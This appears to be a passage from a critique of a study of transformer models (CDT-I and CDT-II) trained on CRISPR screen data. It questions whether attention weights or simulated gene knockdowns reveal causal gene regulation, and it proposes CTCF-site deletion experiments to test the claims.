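| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gene 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

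Gene 3 has an entry of 0.25 for gene 1, even though gene 1 affects gene 3 only through gene 2. So even on this theory, people can't read direct links from the weights. Rohekar and colleagues instead use AAᵀ to estimate how the elements correlate, then check which correlations disappear when other elements are held fixed. Here, the correlation between genes 1 and 3 disappears once gene 2 is fixed, so their algorithm would remove the link between them. The method also allows for hidden common causes.

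In a later paper, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar and colleagues applied a similar idea to a transformer trained on board games. The model was more likely to produce legal moves when its attention indicated a causal structure with high confidence. This suggests that the structure is related to the model's performance, but the result may not carry over to scientific data, because the moves of a game are recorded without error and its rules are known.

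Gene data fit the assumptions poorly:

- **The effects are linear, and A represents them.** Transcription factors often act in combination, and their effects level off. Softmax weights are also never negative, so a gene that represses another has no natural place in A.
- **There are no feedback loops.** Transcription factors regulate each other and sometimes themselves.
- **A correlation disappears only when there is no direct link.** If a second factor compensates whenever the first one changes, a real link can leave no correlation.
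- **Holding a gene fixed blocks the influence that passes through it.** This requires good measurements, which single-cell data do not provide.

Measurement noise can have a large effect. Suppose gene 1 affects gene 3 only through gene 2, and neighbouring genes in the chain correlate at 0.8. The correlation between genes 1 and 3 is then 0.64, and holding gene 2's true level fixed reduces it to zero. But if half the variance in gene 2's measurements is noise, holding the measured level fixed leaves a correlation of 0.47, and the algorithm would probably draw a direct link that doesn't exist.

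Even with perfect data, this kind of test often can't determine direction. The correlations would follow the same pattern if gene 2 regulated both of the others. The method also needs a square matrix that relates elements of one kind to each other. It could apply to CDT-II's RNA self-attention layer, but not to the DNA-to-RNA layer, whose rows are genes and whose columns are DNA positions. And CDT-II is trained to predict each gene's change, which doesn't require its attention to reproduce how genes vary together.

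### The simulated knockdown

Ota ran one test of this general kind on CDT-II. He set a gene's expression to zero in the model's input and compared the predicted changes in other genes with the changes measured in the screen. The two correlated at only about 0.07, while his gradient scores correlated with experimental effect sizes at 0.82. He attributes the poor result to the size of the change, since complete silencing is "an extreme state far outside the training distribution". Gradients measure the model's response to very small changes, which he considers closer to what most drugs do.

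Networks often behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, so the objection is reasonable in principle. But single-cell measurements miss many genes, so a zero for a single gene is common in the data. The gradients also start from an unusual input, in which every gene is at its average level in undisturbed cells. Probably no real cell looks like that, because real cells have many zeros.

The two correlations also test different things. The gradient score measures how strongly each gene's input influences the predictions, and Ota compares it with how much that same gene changed in the experiment. The simulated knockdown predicts how other genes change when one gene's expression falls, which is the subject of a claim about regulation. Gradients could be used to predict this too. Ota would take the gradients of all the predictions with respect to *GFI1B*'s expression alone, reverse their signs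 because silencing lowers expression, and compare them with the changes measured after CRISPRi silenced *GFI1B*. If the size of the simulated change is the problem, these gradients should match the measured changes well, and simulated reductions of 10% or 20% should match them better than a reduction to zero.

Simulated knockdowns can be expected to fail for a more basic reason. CDT-II is trained to predict the difference between *JUN*'s level in a cell and its average in undisturbed cells. When CRISPRi silences *GFI1B* in a real cell, the input measured from that cell already shows the effect on *JUN*. In a simulated knockdown, *GFI1B* is lowered but *JUN*'s input stays the same. If that input is the average level, the correct prediction is no change in *JUN*. A model that did its task perfectly would therefore predict no response in any gene except *GFI1B*, whether the simulated reduction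 was 10% or 100%.

The 0.07 counts against Ota's claim that the task forces the model to learn how one gene affects another, though it doesn't show that CDT-II does its task badly. If *GFI1B*'s weights described a causal mechanism that the model uses, lowering *GFI1B* alone would change the predictions for its targets in the directions seen in the screen. Larger reductions would have larger effects, and lowering an unrelated gene would not produce the same pattern. For the test to be fair, Ota would first have to retrain the model on undisturbed expression.

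This kind of simulated knockdown is possible for only two of the five held-out genes, *GFI1B* and *CD52*, because the other three are not in the model's expression input.

### Deleting the CTCF site

In the cell, Ota suggests using CRISPR to delete the CTCF site identified from CDT-I's gradients for *FNDC5*. He notes that the gradient peak locates the site only to within 128 bases. Researchers would therefore need to use other data to choose the exact binding sequence, then confirm that the deletion stops CTCF from binding there.

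CDT-I predicts how much *FNDC5* changes when CRISPRi silences the enhancer, so the gradient peak means that this effect depends on the site. The matching experiment would silence the enhancer both in cells with the site and in cells without it. Measuring *FNDC5* before and after the deletion, without silencing the enhancer, would be informative but wouldn't quite match the prediction. In the original screen, silencing reduced *FNDC5* to about 27% of its normal level. The table shows what two hypotheses predict, with normal expression set to 100.

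| Cells | *FNDC5* with the enhancer active | *FNDC5* with the enhancer silenced | Effect of silencing (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site intact | 100 | 27 | −1.31 |
| Site deleted, if the enhancer needs the site to reach *FNDC5* | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Site deleted, if the site acts separately and doubles expression | 50 | 13.5 | −1.31 |

*FNDC5* expression falls after the deletion under both hypotheses, so a fall alone would not show that the site connects the enhancer to the gene. The effect of silencing the enhancer, however, differs between the two hypotheses. Before the experiment, Ota could also edit the site out of the DNA sequence, compute new Enformer vectors and record how CDT-I's prediction changes. He ranks the gradient peak only by size, so this would add a predicted direction.

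*FNDC5* was chosen for its unusually large effect, which chance may have inflated, so researchers should first check that they can reproduce it. A result of no change would be hard to interpret fully, because a neighbouring CTCF site might take over, but it would still count against the claim that this particular site is critical.

Ota argues that the gradients identified the relevant site among many. He says the genome has about 55,000 CTCF sites, which is roughly one per 56,000 bases, or two per window on average. If this window is typical, picking the right one would not be very surprising. A second CTCF site lies under the attention peak, on the other side of the enhancer. Deleting it separately would compare the two methods directly. If only the site identified by the gradients mattered, that would support gradient attribution and count against reading the attention map as mechanism.

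One gene can't establish how reliable either method is. A larger experiment could cover perhaps 50 windows, each around an enhancer with a confirmed target. Before making any deletions, researchers would choose one site in each window by attention, one by gradient and one at random from sites with similar Enformer vectors and distances to the enhancer. Attention would have to be better than the random choice at finding sites that matter, because the random sites already have the features that Enformer can recognise.
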